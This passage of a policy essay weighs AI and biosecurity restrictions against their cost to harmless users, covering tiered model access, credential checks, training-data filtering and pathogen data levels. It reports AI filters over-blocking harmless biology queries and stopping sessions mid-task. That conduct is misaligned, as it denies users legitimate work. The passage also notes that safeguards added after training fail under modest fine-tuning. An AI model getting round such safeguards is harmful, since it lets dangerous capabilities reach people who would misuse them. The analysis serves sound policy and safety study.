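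Restrictions may also drive away researchers who are not dangerous. Zhu and the scientists who want tighter limits on mirror biology disagree partly about how much medical research would be lost under a ban, and a ban in one country might only move that research abroad. Common rules among the leading countries would make this less likely. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, says that safeguards on private models may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without them. It therefore also recommends protections outside the models, such as checks on physical supplies.

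### The risk of waiting

Waiting to impose restrictions until somebody is close to the dangerous capability, as these objections might suggest, risks harm that can't be undone. A government can, however, lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary.

People are likely to disagree about whether a restriction is worthwhile because they disagree about the chance of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs harmless users $1 billion a year and aims to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the rule is worthwhile if it removes at least a tenth of the risk. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and even a rule that removed all the risk would cost ten times what it saved. Nobody can estimate the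 chance of an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI precisely enough to settle which case applies.

Restrictions can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient whose treatment was delayed. But these losses usually grow with time, so a short restriction does limited damage, whereas a single release of a self-spreading pathogen or AI system could do all of its damage at once. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when the restriction is narrow and policymakers have a realistic plan for loosening it.

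### Tiered access

A company can narrow a restriction after release, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one model under two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms but thought that waiting for better filters would delay the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers could therefore use the model at once, while people with biology questions had to wait. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) writes that users reported harmless requests setting off the filters and some sessions stopping mid-task.

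In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its filters learn from, asked outside experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the filters. In its tests, the model switched to a weaker model on biology questions about 85 percent less often. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results then passed the filters. In November, early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology.

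Anthropic measured these figures itself, and they count all blocks, not only mistaken ones. A filter could block less because it had become more precise or more lenient. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, but outsiders would need to know how often dangerous requests get through to check this.

The remaining loss falls mainly on professional scientists. In August, Fable still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to the older Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes an access programme for life scientists, developed with the American government, that had enrolled its first participants. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, life scientists could apply for advanced capabilities through a verification programme, according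 to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. How much such access reduces the loss depends on how quickly Anthropic approves applicants and whether small or foreign laboratories qualify.

### Access based on identity

A filter can only act on what a user writes, and people can lie about their reasons. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which parts of a virus are recognised by human antibodies. A vaccine researcher and somebody who wants to defeat the vaccine could ask it in the same words.

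Wybitul proposes that developers sort sensitive topics into categories and decide what proof of identity or training each requires. When a model produced an answer in a restricted category, the system would check whether the user had the right credentials. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per person, might be enough for moderately risky topics. The riskiest topics might require an official certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

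If developers asked for credentials only where they now refuse everyone, no harmless user would be worse off, and some would gain access. But requiring credentials for answers that are now freely available would cause new spillover for harmless users. Wybitul estimates from usage data for Anthropic's models that even a crude system covering every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. The conclusion that this burden would be minimal is a judgement. A virologist might meet the check in almost every session, while most other people never would.

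The proposal has not been tested as a whole. It would link people's names to sensitive questions, risking surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could also lose access, so Wybitul suggests approving them manually until a local scheme exists. A credential is also weak evidence of its owner's intentions, as insider threats to model weights show.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

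Developers can instead try to leave hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start, but the same material may support useful abilities. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to remove all potentially dangerous information without harming a model's beneficial knowledge of biology, and that a model may still combine harmless facts into a dangerous ability.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also largely resisted attempts to teach them the missing material using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after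 training failed with less than a tenth as much text.

This is some of the best evidence that a developer can reduce a hazard without much loss of a model's general ability, and it matters most for open models, where filters on a company's servers offer no protection. But the models were small by current standards, and the finding about unrelated subjects doesn't rule out a loss for virologists. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question or found by a search tool, so filtering protects less when a model works as an agent with internet access.

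The results for specialised biological models are less reassuring. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2, one of the models whose developers had left out viral data, became better at predicting human viruses after several of them trained it further on such viruses. The experiments measured different abilities, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that leaving data out of a model may achieve little if anyone can add it back later.

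### Pathogen data, exemptions and expiry dates

The five Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose are an attempt to control that data while leaving most of biology alone.

| Level | Data covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms |
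| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known forms, for virus families that could cause human pandemics |

The controls become stricter at each level above zero. They would apply only to newly created data, so scientists would keep the data they already have. The proposal could also benefit some researchers. If the most hazardous data were hard to get, developers would have less reason to keep biological models closed. Common standards could also improve the quality of data for legitimate training. These benefits are predictions, and the levels still need testing, for example by training models with and without particular kinds of data.

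Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing can save many lives. This exemption is easier to defend than a general one for important research, because outsiders can see whether there is an outbreak. Broader wording can be dangerous. For example, countries could use the exemption for peaceful nuclear energy to complete the hardest steps towards a bomb.

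An expiry date also limits spillover, because legislators must justify the rule again to keep it. The methamphetamine controls are a reason to want one, since their burden on harmless buyers can outlast their benefits. But a rule may lapse because a legislature is busy or divided, even if the danger has grown. Automatic expiry is therefore better suited to harms that a government could still repair than to irreversible dangers, which are better handled by a required review that leaves the rule in place by default. There is little direct evidence on how either would work for AI, but Anthropic's experience shows that a restriction can become much narrower within months when the people who run it keep measuring its false alarms and have a commercial reason to reduce them.
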